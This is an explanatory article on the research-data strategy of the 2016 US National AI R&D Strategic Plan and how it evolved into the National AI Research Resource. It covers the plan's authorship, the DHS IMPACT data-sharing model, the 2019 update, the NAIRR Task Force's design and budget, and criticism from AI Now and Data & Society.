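# Shared AI datasets and test environments in the 2016 US research plan, and the National AI Research Resource

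## What did Strategy 5 of the 2016 plan ask for, and why?

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) set priorities for AI research funded by the US government. It was written by the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science and technology policy across federal agencies. The fifth of the plan's seven strategies called for the government to help supply researchers with datasets, environments for training and testing AI systems, and open-source software. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024, offers researchers and students some of the same resources, along with computing power. In 2016 the drafters were mostly concerned with data and expected companies to rent out the computers.

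### Who wrote the plan

On May 3, 2016, the Obama administration announced a new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence within the council. On June 15, that subcommittee assigned the writing of a research strategy to a sister body, the Subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), which coordinates federal research on computing. NITRD formed a task force under Lynne Parker of the NSF and Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Other members came from agencies including the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. NITRD's co-chairs signed the 2016 plan's cover letter on October 13, four months after the subcommittee assigned the work.

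The subcommittee had told the plan's drafters to concentrate on areas where industry was unlikely to invest. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015. The drafters assumed that company spending would keep growing, so they needed to identify the gaps it would leave. Their seven strategies covered long-term research, collaboration between humans and AI, ethical and legal implications, safety and security, shared datasets and environments (Strategy 5), standards and benchmarks, and the research workforce. The 2019 and 2023 editions kept Strategy 5 under its original title.

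### Why the drafters called data a public good

The argument for Strategy 5 is that an AI system's performance depends heavily on the variety, depth, quality and accuracy of its training data, so the benefits of AI will grow only as far as somebody develops such resources and makes them available. The plan, from the National Science and Technology Council, calls this a "public good" challenge. It says progress would suffer if only the few entities that already held valuable datasets could train and test AI, but that any government action would have to respect commercial and individual rights in the data.

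Economists call something a public good if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep out people who do not pay. Street lighting is a standard example. Private firms produce too little of such goods because they cannot charge for them. In the plan's introduction, the drafters assumed that some research would attract too little industry money because of "the typical underinvestment problem surrounding public goods."

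Datasets meet half of the definition of a public good. Any number of laboratories can train on copies of the same images without using them up, but an owner can easily exclude people by keeping the files on a private server or selling licenses. Economists call goods that are non-rival but excludable "club goods". A dataset becomes fully a public good only after somebody publishes it.

The distinction matters because it separates two problems. Some useful data do not exist because nobody could recover the cost of gathering them, and the standard remedy for that underinvestment is public funding. Other data exist, but a company keeps them to itself. Paying for new data addresses this exclusion only indirectly; somebody has to persuade, pay or compel the owner to share. Compulsion could discourage companies from collecting data, since exclusive use may be why they collect them. The plan's concern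 about a "few entities" is about exclusion, while the theory it cited is about underinvestment. It asked for new datasets and for responsible access to good ones without separating the two cases.

Test environments fit the definition less well than data do. A simulator's code can be copied as easily as a dataset, but a robot arena or a live test network has a limited number of slots, and when one team books a slot, others can't use it. Data about people pose a different problem, because each additional user adds some risk of misuse or exposure, even when copying the data costs nothing.

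### What they wanted from datasets

The first of Strategy 5's three subsections covers data and begins with reproducibility, the ability of other researchers to repeat a result. The 2016 plan describes a shortage of vetted, openly available datasets with known provenance, meaning a record of where the data came from and how people collected and changed them. Without that record, a second laboratory that gets a different result cannot tell whether the method failed or the data had changed. The plan calls for researchers to be able to reproduce results both with the same data and with different data. Using different data is the stricter test, because a method can do well on one dataset by relying on its quirks.

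Strategy 5 also called for datasets that represent hard real-world problems and not simplified versions of them. Real databases are often inconsistent, incomplete and noisy, and researchers have to clean, merge, transform and reduce them before use. The plan treated how this preparation affects data quality as an open research question. Strategy 5 did not discuss labeling, the work of attaching the right answer to each example, which takes much more work than publishing an agency's raw files. Elsewhere, the plan noted that image-recognition systems depend on a great deal of human labeling.

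For speed, the 2016 plan gave first priority to data that government already held, then to data that federal funding could produce, and then, "to the extent possible," to data held by industry. This order follows how much control agencies had over the data. Industry's data came last even though it had prompted the worry about a few dominant entities, and the plan offered no way to obtain it beyond encouragement.

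The 2016 plan acknowledged that owners take on risk when they share data. A recipient may use the data improperly, a release may disclose inaccurate or private information, and de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details, has limits. The plan called for technologies that make sharing safer, and for sharing that follows the law and ethical practice, but it did not choose a technique or specify how much remaining risk would be acceptable.

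IARPA, Matheny's agency, had already issued a Request for Information on novel training datasets and environments to advance AI, which Strategy 5 cites in a footnote to its passage on provenance. Such a request collects ideas and commits no money, but it is one of the few actual federal activities in Strategy 5.

The council's companion report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came closer to proposing a concrete program. Its second recommendation was that federal agencies "should prioritize open training data and open data standards in AI." As a potential step, it suggested an "Open Data for AI" initiative that would release a significant number of government datasets, with emphasis on data useful for social problems, and encourage open data standards across government, universities and companies. The report encouraged the release of data where neither personal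 privacy nor trade secrets were at stake. Strategy 5 was also meant to make it possible to share some of the data that raised those concerns.

### IMPACT, the program to copy

The second subsection is about making resources "responsive to commercial and public interests," but most of it concerns repositories. The 2016 plan said that existing repositories often could not handle growing datasets, held little information on provenance, and did not let users search by what the data meant. As a better model, it cited a Department of Homeland Security cybersecurity program, the Information Marketplace for Policy and Analysis of Cyber-risk and Trust (IMPACT).

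Security researchers need records of real network traffic and real attacks, but the organizations that hold such records seldom release them. CAIDA's *The IMPACT Project* lists the reasons as privacy, security, proprietary information and legal risk. (CAIDA, an internet-measurement center at the University of California San Diego, supplied data to the program, which was called PREDICT until the end of 2015.) IMPACT centralized the catalog and the paperwork, while the suppliers and hosts delivered the data. Its manager, Erin Kenneally, called it "a matchmaker between data supply and demand" in the Department of Homeland Security's *IMPACT is Advancing Cyber Security R&D* (2016). Kenneally was also one of the contributors the plan's drafters thanked, which may partly explain why a cybersecurity program became the example for AI.

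A researcher first applied for an account, and a coordinating center checked the application. Applicants had to be in the United States or a partner country; IMPACT's home page lists seven partners, including Australia, Israel and Japan. The researcher then searched the catalog and requested a dataset. According to IMPACT's *Account Requests*, the next steps depended on how sensitive the data was. For "quasi-restricted" data, the middle level, the researcher clicked to accept the terms, the center checked that the request matched the stated purpose, and the supplier decided whether to approve it. For restricted data, the researcher also had to sign a written agreement with the center.

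This was a useful template because it addressed several of the risks that the drafters had listed and gave owners a say over each release of sensitive data. But it also made the data harder to get and use. *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), which describes a competing public dataset, objects that IMPACT required registration and vetting before any use and that owners often limited how and where researchers could work with the data. Blackfire Technology, the contractor that ran the portal from July 2017 to July 2018, reported in *IMPACT Portal* (2018) that its staff now approved requests on the first business day, where it had once taken a week or more. However, some requests from abroad waited for months at partner organizations, researchers struggled to get their legal departments to approve the agreement, and prospective users had trouble finding the portal with a search engine.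 Vetting helped at least once, in 2017, when somebody flooded the system with computer-generated account requests and the staff spotted patterns in the names and addresses. Blackfire thought that an automated process would have let many of them in.

Funding turned out to be the larger weakness. By October 2018 the program's home page said that IMPACT would shut down that December for lack of funding. The notice is preserved in a mailing-list exchange among network engineers, in which Woodcock (2018) promised that his organization would keep supplying its own data directly. The program continued past that December. IMPACT's *Dataset Spotlight* (2019) advertised new data in August 2019, and CAIDA's *ASSISTS* gives August 31, 2020 as the end of the center's agreement to take part. By October 2021 Heidemann, Mirkovic and colleagues, in *Collecting, Labeling, and Using Networking Data*, described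 IMPACT in the past tense, as a program that had "operated for nearly a decade."

The same researchers noted that networking and security still had no large, well-labeled datasets like ImageNet, the huge collection of labeled pictures used in computer vision. IMPACT was meant to serve security research in general, so it would be unfair to fault it for not producing them. But the plan's drafters had proposed it as a pattern for AI, and years later its own field lacked the kind of data machine learning most needed. An NSF-funded successor, CLASSNET, lets users contribute labels. *Community Datasets* (Mirkovic, Heidemann and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "Akin to DHS IMPACT but lower friction." Its portal had around 100 users after about a year.

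The 2016 plan said that AI research "would benefit from comparable programs across all AI applications." IMPACT had a department's backing, a manager and a budget, and it still ran short of money within two years of the plan. Strategy 5 gives the comparable programs no budget, lead agency or deadline. It also sets no target, such as a number of datasets, for judging success. Some of these omissions were deliberate. The covering letter left agencies free to follow their own missions and budgets, and the plan's first recommendation left the division of labor to a later "implementation framework," under which funding programs might prove necessary. A strategy for some fifteen agencies could hardly have assigned money that Congress had not appropriated, but it could have named an agency to go first.

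### Where the test environments went

The title of Strategy 5 includes "environments for AI training and testing", and the introduction mentions interactive testbeds and simulation environments. The three subsections that follow barely mention them, and none explains what a shared simulator should contain, who would maintain it or which fields needed one most.

The 2016 plan returns to testbeds under Strategy 6, which covers standards and benchmarks. Government holds large amounts of mission-sensitive data that it cannot hand to outsiders, so the plan suggests that agencies could set up secure, curated environments where academic and industrial researchers can work with it. Unlike a driving simulator or a robot course, this kind of testbed is a way to share data without releasing copies. It addresses the privacy problem of Strategy 5 more directly than anything in Strategy 5 does.

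Strategy 6 also has the better precedents for shared AI data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, started the Text Retrieval Conference in 1992 to evaluate methods for searching large text collections, and more than 250 groups have participated. Federal face-recognition tests began in 1993 with a standard set of photographs and a common procedure, and grew into a program that distributes data, poses challenge problems and runs some evaluations on data competitors never see. The plan credits both with advancing their fields. Unlike IMPACT, both are AI programs, and both tie the data to a task and a score, which gives researchers a reason to take part.

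### Open software and rented hardware

The last subsection covers open-source toolkits, which had already made advanced methods available to any developer with an internet connection. The 2016 plan lists three examples: Weka, a general machine-learning toolkit; MALLET, for machine learning on text; and OpenNLP, for language processing. It also mentions free programming languages such as R and Python. The list was only a sample, but it was old-fashioned for October 2016 because it left out deep-learning frameworks such as TensorFlow, which Google had released as open source almost a year earlier.

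Strategy 5 asked government to contribute algorithms and software to open-source projects "whenever possible," to favor open formats and shared standards for describing what data mean, and to use open AI tools in its agencies' own work. Since agencies have particular concerns about privacy and security, the plan suggested a task force to look for promising uses across government and identify the obstacles to each. Here, too, companies and universities had already begun such work, and the case for federal action is weaker than it is for data.

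This is the only subsection that mentions computing power. The plan noted that cloud services already offered functions such as image classification on demand, and that many provided specialized hardware, including systems built on graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in deep learning. It called it "reasonable to assume" that specialized AI hardware, including processors modeled on the brain, would also become widely available through the cloud. Entrepreneurs could therefore build products without buying expensive machines. Treating computing differently from data makes sense in economic terms, because an hour on a processor is a private good, which one customer uses up and the seller can refuse to another. The public-good argument for sharing data therefore does not apply to computing.

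The 2016 plan called barriers to innovation "extremely low" only for narrow AI domains, meaning systems built for one specialized task, and only relative to many other technologies. The claim concerned entrepreneurs applying existing methods, who can rent a little computing time and pass the bill to customers. A university group trying to develop new methods at large scale has no customers to cover its computing costs, and Strategy 5 doesn't estimate those costs or propose who should pay them.

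## How did a call for shared data become a proposal for shared computing?

Strategy 5 first called for shared computing in June 2019, when the National Science and Technology Council published a second edition of the plan under the Trump administration. This edition reprinted the 2016 text of all seven strategies and added shaded boxes of new text before each one. Within a year, Stanford University and a commission advising Congress had proposed a national service to give researchers computing and data together, and Congress took up the idea.

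### What the 2019 edition added

The new text for Strategy 5 is a little over two pages long and mostly about data. It covers labeling, which the 2016 version of Strategy 5 left out, and says that without investment in labeling and curation, many datasets might be "of limited use in an AI context." The 2016 text had called for safer sharing in general terms, and the new text names two techniques for it. CryptoNets lets a neural network work on encrypted data without the key, and differential privacy puts a measurable limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its data.

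The editors turned to computing last, writing that "data alone are of little use" unless researchers can bring computing power to bear on large public datasets. Federal money might cover the computing for federally funded research, but some companies and universities might need more, and the editors saw "a national need to study and invest in shared computational resources." They did not name an agency or an amount. The 2016 passage reprinted two pages later includes a prediction that specialized AI hardware would become widely available through the cloud. The two passages are compatible because a university may be able to rent one chip but unable to afford thousands for a month.

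The 2019 edition also lists what agencies had done for Strategy 5 since 2016:

- The Department of Transportation sponsored a naturalistic driving study, which recorded more than 5.4 million trips by more than 3,400 drivers. Each car carried a forward radar, four video cameras, accelerometers, a positioning system and a lane tracker. Summaries are public, but researchers need ethics training before they can see the detailed records.
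- The Department of Veterans Affairs was building a data commons, which the editors expected to be the largest linked set of medical and genomic data in the world. They did not say how many veterans it covered.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran STRIDES, a partnership with commercial cloud companies that gives researchers access to major NIH-funded datasets stored in the cloud. The entry has no figures for data or users.
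- The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, hosted more than 246,000 datasets and pieces of code on two public websites. It was also working to make cloud computing available for federally funded AI research.

The driving study best matches what the 2016 plan called for, because it is large, was collected on real roads and controls access to its sensitive data. The 246,000 figure is weaker evidence because it counts everything agencies had posted, whether or not it could be used to train a model. Two of the four entries are partly about cloud computing, so agencies were already finding it hard to separate access to data from access to machines.

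### The executive order of February 2019

Much of the new text on computing quotes *Executive Order 13859* (2019), which President Trump had signed four months earlier. The order's fifth section gave agencies instructions on data, models and computers, several with deadlines, which Strategy 5 had lacked.

Every agency had to review its data and models for ways to open them to outside AI researchers and to improve the inventories people use to find them. Within 90 days, the White House budget office had to ask the public which federal data and models should be easier to access or better in quality, and investigate the barriers to those improvements. Within 180 days, agencies had to consider how to improve the data that researchers had prioritized.

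The order directed the secretaries of Defense, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Energy, and the heads of NASA and the NSF, to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers, for instance by assigning them more of the time that agencies allocate at their own discretion or hold in reserve. It also called for a separate report, due within 180 days, recommending ways to make cloud computing easier to use in federally funded AI research. The order provided no new money, so more machine time for AI probably meant less for other fields. It did not create a shared service or mention the 2016 plan.

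### Why computing had become scarce

To support their statement that computing needs were rising fast, the editors cited an OpenAI analysis now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. It estimates the computation used to train well-known AI systems, either by counting arithmetic operations directly or by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made deep learning popular in 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, took about 300,000 times as much computation. From 2012, the amount of computation doubled every 3.4 months, compared with every two years before then. At the older pace, it would have grown roughly sixfold in five years. OpenAI expected its estimates to be off by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold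 increase.

The timing helps explain why the 2016 drafters were optimistic. According to OpenAI, large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 graphics processors, because adding more brought diminishing returns. Researchers greatly raised that limit in 2016 and 2017, around the time the plan came out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

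But this trend describes the systems that used the most computation, and OpenAI also listed important work that used little. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used only about 15 times as much computation as AlexNet. A university group could still invent a method but could not easily test it at the largest scale.

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It used the conferences outside AI to estimate how many AI papers each group would have published if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

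The gap therefore existed among universities as well as between universities and companies. The evidence that computing caused it is less direct. It comes from an analysis of the papers' text, which found that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did. Deep learning also needs big datasets and scarce specialists, and Ahmed and Wahed describe firms' advantage in both. They attribute the gap only partly to computing, though they conclude that government may have to provide a national research cloud. Congress already had a bill for one when their paper appeared in October 2020.

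### Stanford and the National Security Commission

John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, co-directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), proposed that cloud. They began organizing support in 2019 and published their call on March 28, 2020, on a page now headed Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They described shortages of computing power and meaningful datasets, and wrote that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena. Their "National Research Cloud" would offer academics affordable high-end computing, secure access to large government datasets such as Medicare records, and expert help. They asked for a task force from government, universities and industry to set it up.

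The leaders of 22 universities had signed a joint letter of support, which Stanford at first held back because of the pandemic. The universities had sent it by the end of June, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). Some supporters stood to gain, since Amazon and Google rent out cloud computing and leading universities would be strong applicants for it. However, the example Etchemendy gave in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) was a researcher at a college in Kansas.

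The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense, made a similar recommendation in March 2020, the same month as Stanford's call. Much of the NAIRR's later design, including its name, comes from NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). The commissioners described a growing divide between the "haves" in the private sector and the "have nots" in academia. They asked Congress for a task force led jointly by the NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li envisioned a far larger program, costing $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

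Neither Stanford's call nor the commissioners' recommendation cites the 2016 plan. The commissioners based their recommendation on the 2019 executive order and cited Stanford's "similar proposal" in a footnote. But one of the 15 commissioners, Jason Matheny, had co-chaired the group that drafted the 2016 plan, and he may have brought ideas from it to the commission.

### Proposals that stayed with data

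Other advocates stayed closer to the original Strategy 5. One recommendation from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called for agencies to build shared pools of training data for fields such as agriculture, education and policing. One example was a representative set of faces for testing facial recognition. The recommendation does not mention computing or the 2016 plan. Its further reading includes a December 2018 report by Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, who had responded two months earlier to the government's request for comments on updating the plan.

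In *A National AI for Good Initiative*, Sun, Mak and colleagues asked the Biden administration for at least $100 million a year to find, create and release datasets. They also asked for real-world testbeds, open-source libraries and secure labeling tools. Together, these requests cover nearly everything in Strategy 5. Their precedents include the driving study and the veterans' data commons listed in the 2019 edition. For computing, they pointed to the National Research Cloud. So by early in the Biden administration, the work of Strategy 5 had split into two proposals, and Congress had already acted on the one that included computing.

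### The 2020 Act

Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced a bill for a NAIRR task force on June 4, 2020. Inside Tech Media's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020) described its aim as a roadmap for a national research cloud. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) credits the institute with leading the effort alongside the 22 universities and a bipartisan group of lawmakers. Congress included the measure in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defense authorization, which became law on January 1, 2021.

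The Act, in the U.S. Code's *National AI Research Resource Task Force* (2020), defines the NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students in all scientific fields access to "compute resources, co-located with publicly-available, artificial intelligence-ready" datasets from government and elsewhere. The system also includes a research environment with educational tools and user support. "Co-located" means that the data sit next to the processors, so nobody has to move huge files before starting work. "Artificial intelligence-ready" implies that somebody has already cleaned and labeled the data.

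This wording comes almost directly from the commission, which had proposed "compute resources, co-located with AI-ready government data sets," along with teaching tools and help for users. The Act also repeats the commission's list of capabilities, including "resident data engineering and curation expertise" and a "user interface portal." The commission's influence on the Act is the best-documented influence in this history. A House committee text from June 2026 still relies on the Act's definition (House Science Committee, 2026).

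Lawmakers limited the definition to publicly available data, although Stanford's main example had been protected health records. The definition also leaves out testbeds, which are half of Strategy 5's title. In a March 2020 draft of the wider Act, the House Science Committee (2020) had found that researchers had limited access to datasets, computing resources and "real-world testing environments." That finding is the closest match to Strategy 5 in the legislation, but it does not cite the strategy.

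The Act did not build anything. It told the NSF, in coordination with OSTP, to set up a Task Force of 12 people, four each from government, universities and private organizations. They were to investigate whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for creating and sustaining one. The roadmap had to cover:

- goals and measures of success
- who would own and govern the resource
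- the computing, data and support it needed
- barriers to the use of government datasets, and how to remove them
- security, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- long-term funding, including partnerships with companies

An interim report was due 12 months after the members' appointment, and a final one six months later.

### Lynne Parker's account

The Task Force began work in June 2021. Its co-chairs were Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF and Lynne Parker, by then at OSTP, according to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021). Parker had also co-chaired the drafting of the 2016 plan, with Matheny. She then helped lead the development of the 2019 executive order and oversaw the 2019 update of the plan, according to a biography from the SC19 supercomputing conference.

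Parker's public explanations show how the emphasis expanded from data to include computing. In April 2019, Parker said in SC19's *On the Front Lines of the White House AI Initiative* that part of the job was to make computational research more accessible, "beyond just the big companies." On leaving government in 2022, Parker told Federal News Network that AI research was too often open only to the few "who have access to large-scale computational and data resources." The 2016 drafters had worried about the few entities that already held valuable datasets, and Parker was making the same argument about both data and computing. The 2022 interview covers both the strategic plan and the NAIRR, but Parker did not say that one had led to the other.

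## What did the NAIRR Task Force design?

The Task Force proposed a network of computers, datasets, testbeds and software that researchers would reach through one website, at a cost of about $2.6 billion over six years. Its 12 members held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. They released an interim report in May 2022 and their final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023.

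Lynne Parker co-chaired the Task Force until August 2022. The other members included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Moore, an executive at Google's cloud business, and Dan Stanzione, who directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Moore and Stanzione worked for the two kinds of organization most likely to supply the computing, commercial cloud companies and academic supercomputing centers.

The Task Force set four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It called these goals measurable and suggested indicators for them, such as the number of startups founded by users and the number of papers on AI ethics. Many of these numbers would rise anyway in a growing field, so the Task Force wanted an outside evaluator to compare them, where possible, with earlier trends or with a similar field that had no such resource.

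### Who would run it

A majority of the task force's members wanted the NSF to be the NAIRR's administrative home. The NSF would hire an independent operating entity to run the website, allocate computing time and support users. The operating entity would not own most of the machines, which universities, national laboratories, companies and other resource providers would supply under contracts with various federal agencies. A steering committee of senior officials from those agencies would choose the providers.

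The NAIRR Task Force preferred this arrangement because a single agency would probably have served its own mission and neglected researchers funded by other agencies. But Congress would have to fund several agencies separately for resources, which made up about 85 percent of the budget. If one agency lost its share, the NSF could not easily make up the difference.

### From application to result

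Suppose an economist at a small public university wants to train a model to predict which workers will lose their jobs, first on public surveys and then on confidential federal records. The economist would qualify for access as a researcher at a US university. Nonprofits, government agencies and startups with federal research grants would also qualify. Larger companies would get only limited access, for research in the public interest.

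The economist takes a course on privacy and civil rights, which users would repeat every year, and then signs in to the portal. The portal has a catalog of datasets, software and computers, and users can start a job there, track its progress and get a warning when the money is running low.

Users would pay in credits, which the operating entity would price according to the cost of computing time and storage. For a first experiment, the economist would fill in a short form asking for about $1,000 worth, and staff would answer within two weeks. A larger project would need a full proposal, which outside experts would review in quarterly panels. The experts could approve it, reject it, reduce the number of credits or send the applicant to a different machine. An agency could also award credits along with a research grant. Some services, such as downloading a dataset, would be free.

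The economist would work on the public surveys in NAIRR-Open, a zone designed for easy access, and on the confidential records in NAIRR-Secure, a set of locked-down computing environments that can meet legal requirements such as those for health records. In addition to having credits, the economist would have to apply for the confidential records through the Standard Application Process, which Congress required in a 2018 law as a single route to restricted data from federal statistical agencies.

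In the secure zone, the economist's work would follow the "Five Safes", a framework for research on sensitive data:

- **Safe projects:** reviewers approve the study before it starts.
- **Safe people:** the economist completes training and signs a security agreement, and staff monitor access.
- **Safe settings:** the analysis runs on a central platform with its own security controls.
- **Safe data:** the records have safeguards against anyone working out whom they describe.
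- **Safe outputs:** staff control and check whatever leaves the platform.

IMPACT, the cybersecurity program that the 2016 plan presented as a model, also had a central catalog and let suppliers decide who could use their sensitive data. NAIRR-Secure would add a protected place to work with such data, which would reduce the need to send out copies.

The NAIRR Task Force wanted to store data beside the processors, as in the 2020 Act's definition, both at supercomputing centers and in commercial clouds. Agencies had already begun to do this. The National Institutes of Health, for example, had put more than 36 petabytes of genetic sequences on two commercial clouds. Confidential data could stay elsewhere, so the economist's employment records might not be stored beside the processors.

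A public register would list the project, its team, its data and its methods. The Task Force also expected researchers to publish their papers, code and data as far as possible, though the confidential records would stay protected.

### Rules for data

In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force found that labeling and curating datasets takes many hours of expert work and that standards for both were often missing. The field was changing too fast for the operating entity to write such standards, so under the final plan it would publish a list of acceptable formats and sort datasets into tiers by their documentation. A well-documented dataset would have detailed descriptions, known provenance, a record of past use and a permanent identifier that other researchers can cite.

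The operating entity would also mark some datasets as "analysis-ready". These have a structured format, such as a table, and come with an explanation of how the data was produced and what each field means, related code, summary statistics for checking quality, and an account of earlier analyses. The NAIRR Task Force did not list labels as a requirement, although many AI methods cannot learn without them. It would accept rare or incomplete data in a rougher state, hoping that other users would improve it.

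Most of that improvement would take place in a "data commons", where users share and review data, code and models. Contributors could earn public recognition or preferential access to computing. Access to computing is probably the stronger reward, since researchers usually get little credit for preparing data for others. The Task Force was unsure how well this would work and suggested a trial within the first five years. The alternative was a contract with a commercial data marketplace. The operating entity would quarantine datasets with legal or ethical problems and keep an archive of retired datasets so that researchers could study their biases.

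The members were skeptical of simply pointing users to data.gov, the federal catalog, for government data. It had about 326,000 entries, but the plan describes its scientific numerical datasets as "deeply buried". They were more interested in restricted statistics. In May 2022 they had not decided whether to include confidential data, but the final plan made it part of the full system. This went beyond the 2020 Act, which defined the NAIRR in terms of publicly available datasets. The members expected the NAIRR to launch with only open data, because the legal work on sensitive data would take longer.

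### Testbeds and software

The Task Force brought back testbeds, which the 2020 Act's definition had left out, and distinguished two kinds. A comparison testbed measures whether a new method works better than existing ones, for instance through a competition or a shared simulator. A validation testbed helps developers decide whether a complete system is ready for the next stage of development, such as a field trial after laboratory work.

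Researchers could use validation testbeds for early-stage work, but companies could not use them to validate commercial products. The NAIRR Task Force gives no reason for this limit, but it fits the case for public funding, since a company with a product to sell can pay for its own tests.

The Task Force planned much less for testbeds than for data. The operating entity would connect users to existing testbeds and extend the catalog of federal testbeds already kept by NITRD, the body that coordinates federal computing research. No one would be responsible for building new testbeds in fields that lacked them.

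The operating entity would choose the open-source packages that AI researchers use most and bundle them into a standard environment. Every resource provider would support this bundle, so a program written on one machine should run on another. Software developed with federal money would normally be open source, with exceptions for small businesses on federal grants and for protected data. The draft bill attached to the plan would require officials only to "encourage" open source.

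### How much computing

The NAIRR Task Force wanted a mix of university machines and commercial clouds, including at least one experimental system with unusual hardware. It also called for at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The operating entity could buy this machine or use an existing one.

At launch, the system would supply 48 to 60 million hours a year on computers with four graphics processors each. That could give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each, or serve 25,000 people and up to 40 teams working at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Each of those teams would therefore use as much computing as roughly 600 ordinary users.

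Full capacity would be three times as large. The plan says in one place that it would be available near the end of the second year. But the plan also says that each round of funding, held every two years, would supply only a third of the total, which implies a later date.

These targets were modest by the standards of the leading companies. According to the plan, Google had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, the largest training runs would need 25 times as much computation after two years. Academics could have used the NAIRR to train models at the scale of 2020 many times a year, which is useful for studying how large models behave. But it could not have kept them level with the companies.

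### The $2.6 billion budget

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The parts add up to $2.65 billion, though the NAIRR Task Force gives the total as about $2.6 billion. The plan's summary also puts the operating entity's costs at $55 million to $65 million a year, $5 million less than in the table. The table may count the cost of the evaluation twice, since an appendix says the operating entity's funds should cover it. Without the double count, the total would be $2.62 billion.

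The money for resource providers would come in three rounds of $750 million each, one every two years. Each round would include at least six awards of up to $200 million. A $200 million award would include about $90 million to buy a machine and $110 million to run it for six years. Once all three rounds were in place, the system would have at least 18 providers, and a third of its resources could be replaced every two years to keep the hardware from going out of date.

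The members estimated the cost by taking one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and adjusting it for unmet demand, which gave about $53 million for every 1,000 users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would pay for about 42,000 users, far fewer than the 150,000 planned at full capacity. Falling processor prices, which the budget did not account for, might close part of the gap, but the plan does not reconcile the two numbers.

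The budget has no total for data and no line for testbeds. The only separate amount for data is within the operating entity's costs: $10 million for integration and curation in the first year and $5 million a year after that. This comes to $35 million, or 1.3 percent of the total. The real share would have been larger, because data repositories could also compete for the $2.25 billion, though with lower limits on their awards. The members had worked out the cost of computing first and then added estimates for data, software and training, which they did not publish separately.

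### Would it strengthen the largest companies?

The most fundamental objection came from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study the social effects of technology. They argued in a letter to the Task Force that no institution independent of the large technology companies could build enough computing capacity in the short or medium term, so the government would have to rent it from those companies. Because the companies also supply the tools researchers use, renting would deepen universities' dependence on them and make the companies harder to regulate.

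Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called the proposal "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. The letter also quoted John Etchemendy of Stanford, who had proposed the national cloud with Li, as saying that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years.

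Google and IBM representatives replied that no company would have a monopoly if the NAIRR used several clouds, according to FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*. This did not address the critics' worry about a handful of dominant companies. Others saw commercial clouds as a practical advantage. In *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, Cary advised providing computing through CloudBank, an NSF program that gives researchers access to commercial clouds.

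The final plan lists both groups among the organizations that sent comments. It does not address their letter directly, but parts of it are relevant to their argument. The resource would include university and government machines as well as commercial clouds, and the limit on awards and the minimum number of providers would spread the money. Academic supercomputing centers already existed, so the critics' claim that there was no alternative looks too strong. But the NAIRR Task Force set no limit on the commercial clouds' share, which would depend on the results of each funding round, so the companies could still have ended up with most of the money.

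The critics also wanted the government to pause until it had tested ways of opening its data safely. The secure zone, the Five Safes, an ethics advisory board and the decision to begin with open data all address that concern. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society raised a related problem, that a company could later use an academic model in a harmful way that no reviewer had approved. These measures do less to prevent that, and the open-source rule might even make it easier.

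The letter's signers proposed spending the money on scholarships, social research and public consultation instead. The Task Force welcomed research on AI's effects on society as a use of the NAIRR, but it still reserved the money for infrastructure and concluded that the project was "both feasible and advisable." Sarah Myers West, one of the signers, was still skeptical in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

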